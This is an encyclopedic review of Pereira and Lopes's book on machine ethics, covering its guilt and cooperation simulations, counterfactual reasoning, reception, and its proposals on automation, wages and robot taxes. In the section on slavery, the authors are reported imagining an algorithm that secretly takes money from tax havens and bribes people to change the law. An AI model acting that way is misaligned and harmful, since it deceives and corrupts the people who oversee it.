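# Machine Ethics: From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality, by Luís Moniz Pereira and António Barata Lopes

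## The book, its authors and its reception

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could make decisions by moral standards. *Machine Ethics: From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* is a short book on the subject by Luís Moniz Pereira, a Portuguese computer scientist, and António Barata Lopes, who teaches secondary-school philosophy and writes novels. Springer published it in English in January 2020. Pereira and Lopes also call the field computational morality. They hold that trying to write morals into a program helps people understand their own morals better. They also hold that machines able to do mental work will force societies to agree on a new social contract between labour and capital that shares out the wealth the machines produce.

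Pereira, born in Lisbon in 1947, is an emeritus professor at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa. In 1984 he became the first president of APPIA, the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence. He spent much of his career on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. His other main tool is evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread or die out in a population playing a game with fixed rules. Lopes has a master's degree in philosophy, coordinates the social and human sciences department of a school in Almada and has published two novels. He earlier helped with Pereira's *A Máquina Iluminada* ("The Enlightened Machine"), a 2016 book on cognition and computation.

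### How the book came about

Pereira's work on morality and AI was spread across journals, talks and interviews, mostly in English. He and Lopes wanted a single book that Portuguese readers without technical training could follow. According to their preface, Pereira gave Lopes his digital archive and complete freedom to select and arrange the material. Lopes was to pose a curious reader's questions and supply the history of each. The answers would come from Pereira's publications, in plainer words.

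That division of labour broke down over three years of conversation, except that the technical content and the treatment of AI remained Pereira's. Both men ended up writing the questions, the reflections on philosophy and society, and the speculation about the future. The preface lists nearly forty of Pereira's publications from 2008 to 2019 as the starting material.

Pereira and Lopes chose the dialogue form with Plato in mind, and because they think knowledge grows through problems whose solutions open new problems. They admit that it led to some repetition. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates usually refutes his partner's position, whereas Pereira and Lopes set out to present a "cohesive whole", so readers are unlikely to find one author exposing the other's mistakes. Chapter 1 is a continuous essay rather than a dialogue, and it refers to Pereira in the third person.

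NOVA.FCT Editorial, the press of Pereira's faculty, published the Portuguese original, *Máquinas Éticas*, in 2020. Cristina Chabert translated it into English, and Sean Welsh, a machine ethicist from New Zealand, revised the translation. Helena Barbas, a literary scholar who took a master's degree under Pereira, wrote one of the two forewords. João Caraça wrote the other, which introduces the book's political theme by quoting a 1939 note in which his father, Bento de Jesus Caraça, blamed the evils of the machine age on the unequal sharing of what machines produce.

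### Plan, problems and the carousel

The preface divides the 20 chapters into four groups and invites readers to take them in whatever order suits them.

| Chapters | Theme | Examples of chapter titles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Artificial intelligence and the autonomy of machines | "Intelligence: From Natural to Artificial" |
| 4–9 | Social impacts | "Being and Appearance, or the Omnipresence of Algorithms" |
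| 10–16 | Computational morality | "Cognition with or Without Emotions?" |
| 17–20 | The future of AI, power and the digital revolution | "Who Controls What?" |

The labels fit the chapters loosely. Chapter 4, on autonomy in artificial agents, comes under social impacts. Chapter 17, "Employing AI for Better Understanding Our Morals", has the title closest to the book's central idea but is among the chapters on the future.

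Chapter 1 begins with Greek myth. Hephaestus builds gilded servants that can reason and speak. He then builds Pandora on Zeus's orders, as an artefact meant to punish mankind. Prometheus thinks before he acts, while his brother Epimetheus acts first and accepts Pandora. Pereira and Lopes use the myth as a warning, but also for the contrast between the brothers, because they think moral reasoning needs both foresight and hindsight.

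Pereira and Lopes state two moral problems. The political problem is what kind of society people want to build with automation and large-scale data processing. The design problem is how to program machines to decide by principles acceptable to the people who will live and work alongside them. The subtitle matches the design problem more closely. "Machine morals" are the standards a machine would follow. "The machinery of morality" refers to the authors' view of human morals as rules that work as mechanisms, which societies adopt to hold together. They argue on page 4 that people who understood those mechanisms well enough could export them to machines.

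A diagram called the carousel is meant to show how much a designer has to consider. In Pereira's slides for a 2021 talk, *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, the words "what to do" are at the centre of six circles: ethical use, ethical autonomy, human values and ethics, legislation, technical issues and social impacts.

Ethical use concerns people who use machines for bad purposes, for instance by spreading false news or building drones that kill on their own. A machine with ethical autonomy could refuse to take part. Pereira and Lopes do not want machines to end up like the defendants at Nuremberg, who pleaded that they had followed orders. Engineers can already prove some limits on behaviour, for example that a boat's control program will never try to destroy a bridge. The authors concede that they do not know what a proof would look like for the general case, that a machine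 will do nothing unethical. They count this among the technical issues, along with hackers who break in and force a machine to misbehave.

Pereira and Lopes would let a group of machines on Mars have its own morals, since nobody lives there, but they think machines on Earth have to fit the values of the people around them. They think a driverless car should earn something like a driving licence, and that an authority that approved the car on weak tests should share responsibility for an accident. They worry more about the social impact of software than of robots, because programs don't need bodies and so can spread easily anywhere in the world.

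The carousel is useful as a checklist but little more. Pereira and Lopes discuss the circles one at a time and give no rule for cases where two of them conflict, such as when the law permits a use that a community's values condemn. They add only that any number of further carousels could surround the same central question.

### The basic terms

Pereira and Lopes divide morality into two domains. The cognitive domain covers how a single agent reasons about a moral choice, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. The agent imagines the actions open to it, compares their consequences and side effects, and chooses between them. The population domain covers how moral behaviour arises and lasts among many interacting agents, for example whether a few agents that penalise themselves for harming others can make a selfish population cooperative.

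Pereira and Lopes connect the domains by arguing that cooperation in a group depends on what its members can think. They go further on page 5, asserting that someone alone on an island would not need morality. Not every philosopher would accept this. Kant, for example, held that people have duties to themselves, which would apply on the island too. But the assumption suits the book's method, because it allows morality to be represented in a simulation of interacting players.

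The simulations come from evolutionary game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The theory tracks the shares of cooperators and defectors as a whole population plays. In Pereira's models, these shares change through social learning, in which players copy the strategy of a player who has done better. A cooperator who sees that a defecting neighbour has earned more, for instance, starts to defect. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, an article that introduces the book, Pereira adds that players copy only "with some probability", so a weaker strategy need not vanish at once.

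Counterfactual reasoning is working out what would have happened had one acted differently, or had some event not occurred. Pereira's example in the slides is a forest that burns down after a lightning strike and would not have burned without it. In a game, a player can ask whether the other move would have brought a higher payoff. Pereira and Lopes are a little careless about how counterfactual reasoning relates to social learning. On page 5 they say it makes social learning possible, because a person who has seen a mistake can advise others in the same situation, but further down the page they define social learning as imitation. In the slides, Pereira distinguishes a social learner, who looks at how well others did and copies them, from a counterfactual thinker, who imagines an alternative to her own last move and needs no one to copy.

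### Was it the first systematic guide?

Springer's description of *Machine Ethics*, which the library of Pereira's faculty repeats, wrongly calls it "the first systematic guide to machine ethics". *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, came out eleven years earlier and was also fairly systematic. Its publisher billed it as the first book to examine the challenge of building artificial moral agents. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it covered the main lines of research for a general audience and sorted them into top-down approaches, which program an ethical theory into the machine; bottom-up approaches, which rely on artificial evolution or learning; and hybrids.

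Pereira contributed to two more predecessors. In 2011 Cambridge University Press published a collection of more than 500 pages, also with the main title *Machine Ethics*, edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. It includes a chapter by Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, a computer scientist at the Universitas Indonesia. Pereira and Saptawijaya then wrote *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016) for the Springer series in which the dialogue later appeared. Springer advertised it as a book on the fundamentals of machine ethics. It has one part on "the individual realm" and another on "the collective realm", which correspond to the cognitive and population domains.

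The belief that building moral machines teaches people about themselves also predates the book. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Epilogue—(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics*, discussed how designing artificial moral agents feeds back into our understanding of ourselves as moral agents. Beavers (2009), reviewing their book *Moral Machines*, named this as one of its attractions. Pereira's particular contribution is to use evolutionary simulations to seek such self-understanding.

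The book is a personal introduction, for lay readers, to one researcher's programme, with a social argument attached. "Systematic" does not describe it well, and Pereira and Lopes write in the preface that they tried to avoid "the format of the comprehensive academic monograph of an entire domain". *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field available that January, is broader in scope. It reviews attempts to build ethical machines and cites at least seven works by Pereira and Saptawijaya.

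### White's review

In August 2020 Pereira told APPIA's mailing list that the book had its first review. Jeffrey White, a philosopher at the University of Twente, wrote it for *Prometheus*, a journal on innovation, which published it that December. The version he submitted, *Pereira book review* (2020), is warm throughout. White recommends the book to people who work on machine ethics and to policy makers interested in what simulations can contribute to large problems of social coordination. He calls chapter 1 arguably the most important. He is excited that computer models could work like a telescope, showing a society where a set of rules is likely to lead before it adopts them. He writes that the research could help people remake their city without first getting rid of the older generation, which he reads Plato as requiring.

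White offers this as a hope and does not argue for it in detail. He spends much of the review on the forewords and the preface, discusses the first four chapters one by one, and touches on the rest selectively. He reports one result about agreements and compensation from chapter 17, but does not ask whether any of the models resembles a human society closely enough to guide policy.

White finds "surprisingly little mention of these programs" in a book that rests on decades of computer modelling. He observes that Pereira and Lopes accept the results of the earlier research and go on to apply them. He says this in passing and without reproach, but it is probably the most important point in the review for a sceptical reader. Anyone who wants to know what the simulated agents could do, or how sensitive a result was to the numbers chosen, has to go to Pereira's technical papers. Chapter 1 cites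 some of them in footnotes.

White's one real objection concerns religion. Pereira and Lopes use Catholic guilt to illustrate how a useful moral mechanism may have become part of human nature. White thinks they have "sorely missed" that religions are themselves technologies. Alluding to Kant, he argues that people made them to keep the members of a population heading towards a common good from birth to death. On that view one should ask why religions now do so little to help people adapt to rapid change, and whether people have been using them incorrectly.

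The objection is fair, but it extends the book's argument more than it damages it. Pereira and Lopes describe morals as instruments that societies adopt, so they could hardly refuse to describe religions the same way. But if societies have relied on religions to maintain morality for most of history, a model in which players copy whoever scored best omits much of how they did so, since, as White points out, people are born into a religion and then learn its values.

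Before reviewing the book, White had edited *Rethinking Machine Ethics in the Age of Ubiquitous Technology* (2015) with Rick Searle. It contains two chapters that Pereira co-wrote, one with Saptawijaya on bridging the individual and collective realms and one with F. Cardoso on how autonomy might emerge in artificial agents. White calls Pereira "Luis" throughout the review. Such ties are common in small fields and don't make his judgement wrong, but they are a reason to give his criticisms more weight than his praise.

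### Other reception

White's review of the book seems to be the only one in English or Portuguese. Most other public references to it come from Pereira and institutions connected to him. In March 2021 he gave an invited talk on the book at the Universidade Portucalense in Porto, and in April he spoke to the Lions Club of Guimarães. That October he invited APPIA's members to a presentation of *Máquinas Éticas* at his university's rectory.

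Pereira was already well known to the Portuguese press before the book came out. The weekly *Expresso* interviewed him about *A Máquina Iluminada* in 2016, under the title "As máquinas estão cada vez mais humanas", and again in April 2018, when he warned of malicious uses of AI, according to his faculty's news page. No comparable article about *Máquinas Éticas* has turned up, though a local notice could easily have been missed.

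Scholars have paid more attention to Pereira's technical work. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, reviewed *Programming Machine Ethics* for *AI & Society* in 2017. Sean Welsh, who would later revise the English of the dialogue, reviewed it for *Minds & Machines*. The clearest case of a critic using Pereira's ideas came earlier, in a review of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Wallach and Allen doubted that anyone could usefully program ethical principles into a machine from the top down. The reviewer cited a 2007 paper by Pereira and Saptawijaya in reply. Pereira and Saptawijaya had started from judgements about trolley cases that are shared across many populations, found them consistent with the principle of double effect (roughly, that one may cause harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it), and programmed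 that principle. The reviewer thought this undercut Wallach and Allen's doubts, and liked that such a program produces reasons people can follow.

The dialogue does not seem to have provoked anything similar. White gives Pereira's career total on Google Scholar as more than 8,000 citations, but that figure covers decades of work on other things and doesn't show how often this book has been cited. Later papers in the field tend to list the technical publications in passing. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) lists Pereira's 2011 and 2015 chapters with Saptawijaya, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) lists two of the pair's papers on logic programming.

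## How programming morals is meant to explain human morality

The central argument of *Machine Ethics* uses machines to explain human morality, in four steps that Pereira and Lopes spread over several chapters. The first two, which give the book its subtitle, are that morals are mechanisms and that people could program them if they understood them well enough. Third, a programmer can mix agents that have a mechanism with agents that lack it, and see when cooperation lasts. Fourth, if the mechanism sustains cooperation in the simulation, that is evidence of why humans have it. Their main example is guilt. On page 11 they reason that evolution made people capable of guilt, and of inducing it in others, because guilt is useful.

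For the second step, they borrow a maxim from the physicist Richard Feynman, that people understand only what they can build. Writing code forces decisions that a moralist can leave open, such as how many offences trigger guilt, how large a penalty it carries and who deserves it. But on page 6 they admit that nobody yet knows human morals precisely enough to program them. This looks circular, because programming morals would require the understanding it is meant to provide. To avoid this, they begin with a few elements that they take to be common to all moral systems, such as cooperating, admitting guilt, apologising and declaring one's intentions. This approach is sensible, though it leaves most of morality for later.

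Another way to learn about human morals is to collect people's verdicts on dilemmas. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), for instance, supports giving people and AI systems the same dilemmas, partly to learn what makes a good explanation of a moral choice. Pereira and Lopes reject majority verdicts as a guide for machines, because the majority may be wrong and a program that copied it would perpetuate the mistake. Pereira, Han and Lopes repeat the point in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021), an article in *Entropy* that reworks chapter 17, and rely on simulated populations instead.

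### Guilt in a repeated game

The book's claims about guilt are based on an earlier simulation, described in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017). It models a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

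Each player has a guilt counter and a threshold. The counter rises by one when the player does something she considers wrong. At the threshold she can pay a guilt cost, which stands for a sincere apology or self-punishment, and the counter falls again. The partner gains nothing from the payment. In the main analysis, players either had a threshold of zero and paid after every wrong, or never paid at all. That gave five strategies:

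| Strategy | First move | Pays the guilt cost? | Later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiltless cooperator | Cooperate | Never | Cooperate |
| Guilt-prone cooperator | Cooperate | Has no occasion to | Cooperate |
| Guiltless defector | Defect | Never | Defect |
| Stubborn defector | Defect | After each wrong | Defect |
| Reformed defector | Defect | After the first wrong | Cooperate |

A player copied another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β·d)), where d is how many points ahead the other player was and β sets how much the gap matters. In the study β was 1, so a player had a 50% chance of copying someone with the same score and a 73% chance of copying someone one point ahead.

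Pereira and colleagues compared two kinds of guilt. With unconditional guilt, a guilt-prone player took a guilt penalty for every defection, whatever her partner did. Guiltless defectors then dominated the population, however large or small the penalty. With conditional guilt, she took the penalty and reformed only if her partner had cooperated or had visibly taken a penalty for defecting. Reformed defectors then became the most common type, as long as the penalty was neither too small nor too large.

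An example with invented numbers shows why feeling guilt towards players who feel none fails. Suppose a player scores 4 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Any guilt penalty above 1 point makes exploitation score less than cooperation. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, the exploiter ends up with 2.5 instead of 3. But a player who also loses 1.5 after defecting against a guiltless defector ends up with −0.5, while the defector keeps 1, so others copy the defector and guilt dies out.

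In the study, unconditional guilt did more damage because the guilty player also changed her behaviour. At a guilt cost of 1.1, a reformed defector who met a guiltless one took that penalty once, then cooperated for nine rounds while he kept exploiting her. She averaged about −1 point a round and he averaged 1.8. With conditional guilt, she kept defecting against him and both got 0, while two reformed defectors averaged 0.79 with each other.

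The study also gives exact limits for the guilt cost. Let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for being exploited, and Ω the number of rounds. A lone reformed defector is more likely to take over a population of either kind of defector than the reverse when

(T + P − R − S)/2 < guilt cost < (Ω − 1)(R − P).

With the study's payoffs, the guilt penalty has to lie between 1 and 9. Below 1, stubborn defectors win because they can accept the small penalty and keep exploiting others. Above 9, the penalty exceeds everything a pair can gain from nine rounds of cooperation.

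These limits apply to contests between two strategies. When all five strategies competed, reformed defectors were the most common only at costs between about 1 and 1.5. When Pereira and colleagues made the benefit of cooperation four times its cost instead of twice, the range widened to between 1 and 5. They also tried thresholds above zero, so that players defected several times before repenting. The higher thresholds worked up to a point, but they delayed cooperation.

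The book's summary, that a population needs neither too much guilt nor too little, is accurate, but Pereira and Lopes leave out that the winning strategy begins every relationship by defecting. The simulation is an odd picture of conscience because most people in it wrong each new acquaintance once, repent and then behave well.

### Intentions, agreements and apologies

Chapter 17 summarises several other models of the same type. In one, some players could recognise what a partner intended to do. They beat two of the most successful strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that succeeded and changes one that did not. Cooperation also rose, even when there was some noise and reading intentions reduced a player's payoff.

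Players who cannot read each other confidently can make an agreement first. One player proposes it and pays to set it up, and a partner who accepts and then defects owes compensation. Proposers spread when the set-up cost is small enough relative to the benefit of cooperating and the compensation is large enough. Pereira and Lopes report, however, that once the compensation roughly equals the cost of the agreement plus the benefit of cooperation, raising it further brings no improvement (p. 127). For example, if an agreement cost 1 point and cooperation brought 4, compensation of 50 would work no better than compensation of 5.

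They infer that contract law does not need extreme penalties for minor breaches, which could make people unwilling to commit. In the *Entropy* article, Pereira and colleagues write that excessive penalties "would" have such side effects and that there is a "sweet spot". The threshold does not support these stronger claims, because it implies only that higher penalties add no benefit, not that they do harm.

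For larger groups, Pereira and Lopes use a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pot, the pot grows, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. Players who want a commitment from the others can call the project off when someone refuses, or go ahead and restrict what non-contributors receive. Restriction works better than calling the project off in large groups and for very beneficial goods, even when it is expensive to enforce. A central institution that organises the commitments can do better than individuals who arrange their own, though it has to be stricter about how many must join.

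Agreements also affect whether apologies work. In these models, an apology is compensation given to the partner after a mistake, whereas nobody receives the payoff a player loses through guilt. Apology alone does not produce much cooperation, because some players accept compensation and never offer any. Combined with agreements, it produces more cooperation than agreements alone if the compensation is large enough. If it is too small, players repeatedly make agreements, break them and apologise, and cooperation falls below the level that revenge alone would produce.

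This is the most interesting result in the chapter, and it matches common experience of people who are always apologizing. However, Pereira and Lopes call a costly apology "sincere", a word that usually means the person is sorry, and a rich offender can afford many apologies without being sorry.

### Counterfactuals and the princess

Pereira and Lopes use counterfactual reasoning both to judge a single act and to explain how players improve. To judge an act, they ask on page 102 whether the agent would still have reached her goal if the harm had not occurred. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. The five would have been saved even if that person had been elsewhere, so his death is a side effect. In another version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge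 into its path. If the trolley had not hit him, the five would have died, so the harm to him is the means of saving them.

The test detects whether a harm was necessary to the goal, not whether anyone intended it. A bystander who turns the trolley because she hates the man on the side track passes the test even though she intends his death. The book concludes only that a necessary harm "might have been intentional". Pereira and Santos (2019) are less careful when they summarise earlier work on the test in *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*. They treat an action as immoral if the harm was necessary to the goal and as not immoral otherwise. That rule would excuse a factory owner who knowingly poisoned a river, as long as the poisoning did not contribute to his profits.

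The book illustrates counterfactual thinking in a population with the stag hunt. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 points each, a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. A hunter who took a hare while her partner waited for the stag can work out that she would have got one more point by joining him. Pereira and Santos extended the game to groups in which a minimum number must contribute before anyone benefits. A small proportion of counterfactual thinkers was enough to push the whole population towards high cooperation.

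They also found that counterfactual thinking has little effect where players do not need to coordinate, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. There, a player who considers what the other move would have earned always concludes that defecting is better. Pereira and Lopes report the success with the stag hunt but not this limit, although they warn that selfish players can use counterfactuals too. The omission matters because their guilt model uses the prisoner's dilemma. On page 91 they describe guilt as a counterfactual thought followed by self-punishment, whereas the players in the 2017 study lose some of their payoff after certain defections without any counterfactual thinking.

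The princess game, in chapter 16, is about how a single agent reasons. A robot has to rescue a princess from a castle across a river. There are two bridges, one guarded by a giant spider and the other by a ninja. The robot works out that it has a better chance against the ninja, and kills him. The princess refuses to be rescued by something that kills humans. The user then adds a rule against killing humans, which overrides the earlier reasoning, and the robot tries again. A thought balloon shows its reasoning at each stage.

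Pereira and Lopes call the robot's first approach utilitarian, but it considers only its own chances of survival, and a utilitarian would also have counted the ninja's life. The game shows that a program can combine moral rules, revise them and display its reasons. It is weaker as evidence about people, because the designers and the user decide which rule takes priority, and the robot never has to work out for itself why killing the ninja was wrong.

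### What survives and what is right

A strategy can spread without being morally right. Revenge does well in some of the models above, and chapter 17 discusses populations in which defectors punish cooperators, as in the Mafia. This is a problem when Pereira and Lopes draw advice from the results, but not when the aim is only to explain why people have certain morals, because bad customs have explanations too.

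In an earlier simulation study at Pereira's university, agents that balanced selfishness and altruism refused to work with pure altruists, because pure altruists sustained free-riders. Pereira and Lopes conclude from this that the Christian demand to turn the other cheek is unreasonable and breeds distrust (p. 101). But Christians never claimed that turning the other cheek was a winning strategy. They already knew that they would lose something by it, and the simulation only gives them another reason to expect this.

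Pereira and Lopes's best reply is that their standard is benefit to the whole group, not survival. On page 15, they describe producing good as securing the greatest good for the greatest number. But that standard is utilitarian and comes from outside the simulations, and on page 121 they warn that relying on a single system such as utilitarianism could lead to something monstrous. So they still need to explain how to judge the rules that survive.

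*Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?* (2023), a paper written in the same hope of learning about ethics by trying to teach it to machines, raises a related objection that nobody becomes ethical simply by imitating others. Counterfactual thinkers partly answer this objection, since they don't need anyone to imitate. But they consider only their own payoff, and regretting a missed payoff is different from regretting a wrong. Pereira and Santos themselves call this simple version of counterfactual thinking "egotistic".

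### How much the assumptions decide

Pereira and Lopes concede on page 122 that models are just models. This is a large concession, because in the guilt study a single change to the rule for when guilt applies reverses the outcome.

Later work has also qualified the book's advice (p. 11) against instilling guilt towards people who feel none. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) distinguished social guilt, which takes the partner's attitude into account, from non-social guilt, which does not. Non-social guilt is less burdensome but easier to exploit. They found that both can evolve in structured populations, where agents interact with particular neighbours, because guilt-prone agents form clusters that protect them from exploiters. Guilt towards people who feel none is therefore not always self-defeating, and it failed in the 2017 model partly because any agent could meet any other. Human societies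 have neighbourhoods, families and villages, so the later model is probably the better guide to how guilt began.

The successful version of the 2017 model also requires players to see whether a partner has paid the guilt cost after a wrong. Yet Pereira and colleagues describe guilt as private, unlike shame, which is public. They reconcile this with the visible payment by treating it as an honest signal of guilt. The simulation's results would be the same if the guilt cost were called a fine or a penance, so they support only the usefulness of visible, costly repentance.

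Even a realistic model would show only how guilt could have arisen. According to the 2017 study, guilt may have come from cultural pressure instead of biological evolution, and the book repeats this on pages 90 and 91. Researchers cannot easily use a model in which successful strategies spread to distinguish the two, because the same equations describe children inheriting a trait and neighbours copying a habit.

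Pereira and Lopes answer this by checking simulations against other evidence. They write that they look for agreement with what is known from other disciplines (p. 7), and there is some agreement. Pereira and colleagues cite experiments in which guilt made people more cooperative in repeated bargaining games. They also report that psychological experiments support their result about costly apologies. In *When Its Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) developed a separate evolutionary model that connects guilt with apology, although Pereira edited the article for the journal and one of his co-authors reviewed it.

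The introduction to the *Entropy* article also cites contrary evidence that people's own standards of right and wrong explain cooperation, truth-telling and other unselfish behaviour better than rival accounts do. Players who copy whoever earned most have no such standards. The models therefore don't describe how a person with a conscience decides, though they may still explain how the standards arose.

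### Guilt without feeling

Pereira and Lopes do not claim that their agents suffer, and on page 10 they set aside guilt in the existential or Freudian sense. In chapter 11 they argue that emotions matter for their function, as when fear prepares an animal for danger, and that a machine could anticipate danger without glands or a racing heart. They conclude that emotions are patterns of behaviour that a computer can reproduce, not private experiences like seeing yellow.

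This is a respectable position in philosophy, but Pereira and Lopes don't keep to it. On page 91 they write that their results prove that machines "must feel guilt". *Guilt for Non-Humans*, by Pereira, Han and colleagues, defines the emotion as "actual harm done to others from inappropriate action or inaction", which describes being guilty rather than feeling guilty. On page 83 Pereira and Lopes observe that pretending to be brave differs from being brave, even in its results, and the same may be true of guilt.

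It could matter in practice whenever a machine apologises to a person. Chapter 16 ends by saying that an apology is always an apology, whoever makes it. But *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) says that people credit language models with moderate agency and hardly any capacity for experience. Someone who believes that a machine feels nothing may not accept its remorse, however much it has paid. The simulations omit this possibility because every player takes the payment as proof of remorse.

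It is also unclear whether machines need guilt. In the models, guilt restrains players who would otherwise profit from selfishness. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* raises the possibility that machines could apply moral rules more consistently than people because they have no self-interest. Pereira accepts part of this in his slides, where he advises designers to avoid any tension between a robot's interest and the community's from the start. He adds that robots from different makers will compete. If so, the selfishness that guilt has to restrain would come from the companies that build the robots.

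## Work, wealth and rule by algorithm

The political argument of *Machine Ethics* starts from the claim that once a machine can do a person's task for less money, employers no longer need the person (p. 9). Pereira and Lopes expect wages to fall and the owners of the machines to get richer, with AI speeding up a concentration of wealth that was already under way. They predict that people will eventually revolt unless capital and labour first agree on a new social contract. They have in mind something much bigger than the French yellow-vest protests, and they offer the French Revolution as a model.

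In Pereira and Lopes's account, a caste society precedes the revolt. On page 13, they list its castes as the owners of robots, the managers of the machines, the people who train them, and everyone else. A second list, on page 80, drops the trainers and adds executives. The omission makes sense, because they also point out that doctors who teach a program to read X-rays are training their own replacements. Other professionals would lose status too. They imagine an architect on an online platform who gets an email offering a couple of hours' work checking that a layout drawn by software complies with the regulations and signing it.

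The step from cheaper machines to lower wages is the weakest in the book's argument. A machine that takes over one task can make the rest of a job more valuable, as when software analyses the data and a doctor has more time for patients. Pereira and Lopes attribute this reply to the heads of technology companies, and answer on page 76 that most people spend their lives on routine work, such as driving a truck or explaining settled knowledge to a class. That is a reasonable worry, but it shows only that many jobs could disappear. On page 78 they simply assert that new jobs will not make up for the losses. They are more careful on page 50, where they say that computers add to unemployment only if nobody creates new jobs in computing to compensate.

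Pereira and Lopes are sure that a caste society would explode, though other chapters give reasons to doubt it. On page 67 they call technological dictatorship a credible risk, and on page 80 they observe that AI gives states more power to watch and control people. A government with that power might stop a revolt before it began. The owners of the machines would then have little to fear if they refused a new contract.

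The argument from fairness is better because it holds whether or not a revolt is coming. Taxpayers funded much of the research behind AI, and families and schools educated the engineers. Courts and parliaments maintain the order that companies need to make money. Pereira and Lopes conclude that nobody earns a fortune from AI by merit alone, so everyone should share in the benefits. This does not settle how much anyone is owed.

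### The Greek precedent

Pereira and Lopes compare machines with the slaves of ancient Greece. On page 12 they write that Greek civilisation reached its height in the fifth and fourth centuries BC only because slaves did the work. Machines could now do the work for everybody, and Pereira and Lopes see no ethical problem, for the time being, in using them this way. But Greek slavery freed only the owners, so the precedent fits their fears better than their hopes.

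In Chapter 20, Pereira and Lopes observe that movements to free slaves coincided with the Industrial Revolution and with farm machinery that could do the slaves' work. The American South, which they mention, is a poor example. A machine that saves labour at one stage of production can increase the demand for it at another. The cotton gin, a 1790s machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, made cotton so profitable that planters wanted more slaves. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

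The chapter also stretches the word "slave" to cover anyone who works all month for no more than housing, food and transport, and even a manager with an expensive car who works twelve hours a day. Both may lead hard lives, but they can resign and nobody can sell them. Pereira and Lopes then ask whether machines might one day need freeing. Companies own property without being biological persons, so the law could in principle let an algorithm own what it produces. Pereira and Lopes imagine an algorithm that secretly takes money from tax havens and bribes people to pass the necessary laws.

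### Making the machine pay the worker's taxes

The most definite part of the new social contract is a tax. A worker in Portugal helps to pay for other people's pensions, the national health service and the rest of the state. Pereira and Lopes demand that a machine which completely replaces a worker take over those payments (p. 12), and they extend the demand to software (p. 78). If a machine does only part of someone's work, they think the person should work less for the same salary.

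To illustrate the tax's effect with invented figures, suppose a clerk takes home €18,000 a year and the state receives another €12,000 in taxes and contributions on her work. Her employer could buy one of two machines.

| Yearly amounts | Clerk | Cheaper machine | Dearer machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay or running cost | €18,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| Cost to the employer now | €30,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 |
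| Cost with the replacement tax | €30,000 | €22,000 | €32,000 |

Without the tax, either machine costs the employer less than the clerk, and the state loses €12,000, minus any tax it collects on the employer's extra profit. With the tax, the more expensive machine is no longer worth buying, but the employer still saves €8,000 by buying the cheaper one, and the state loses nothing. A clerk replaced by the cheaper machine loses €18,000 a year with or without the tax. The tax protects funding for pensions and hospitals, but it helps her only if the government spends some of the revenue on her.

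An economist who favours the tax would point to the more expensive machine, which costs more to run than the clerk takes home. The employer buys it only because the state taxes her work and not the machine's. Something similar happens in practice. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and, after the 2017 tax cuts, equipment and software at only about 5%.

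An economist who opposes the tax would object that replacing a worker is hard to define. A company that dismissed ten clerks and installed a program would owe the tax, but a new competitor that used the same program from the start would owe nothing. One program might do a small part of the work of thousands of people, and it is unclear how many contributions a company would owe for it, or for how long. The tax would also discourage investment that makes goods cheaper. A government could instead tax profits in general, or tax labour less, without having to define a robot.

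In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) took a middle position. In their model, a government should tax robots while people who trained for routine jobs are still working, and stop once they have retired. That would suit the clerk, who cannot easily start again. But Pereira and Lopes tie their tax to the particular worker a machine replaces, so they have no answer to the case of the new competitor. A broader tax on profits would serve their purpose better.

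### The unemployment forecast

Pereira and Lopes write on page 12 that AI alone will cause 15–20% additional unemployment in 2030. They expect China to reach the top of that range, because its workers have less education on average and will find it harder to stay ahead of machines. They attribute the forecast to reports by McKinsey, the Pew Research Center, the OECD and PricewaterhouseCoopers, among others. Pereira repeats the range and the list of organisations in a short article of February 2020, *From the Machinery of Morality to Machine Morals*. Neither text gives the title of a report that contains the figure.

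The best-known reports from these organisations do not contain the figure of 15–20% additional unemployment. *Machine Ethics* summarises McKinsey's report on page 77, which estimated that 75 to 375 million people, or 3–14% of the world's workforce, would have to change occupation by 2030. People who change occupation are still employed. McKinsey's figures also imply a workforce of about 2.7 billion, so 15–20% additional unemployment would put 400 to 540 million more people out of work. That is more than McKinsey's highest estimate for people changing occupation.

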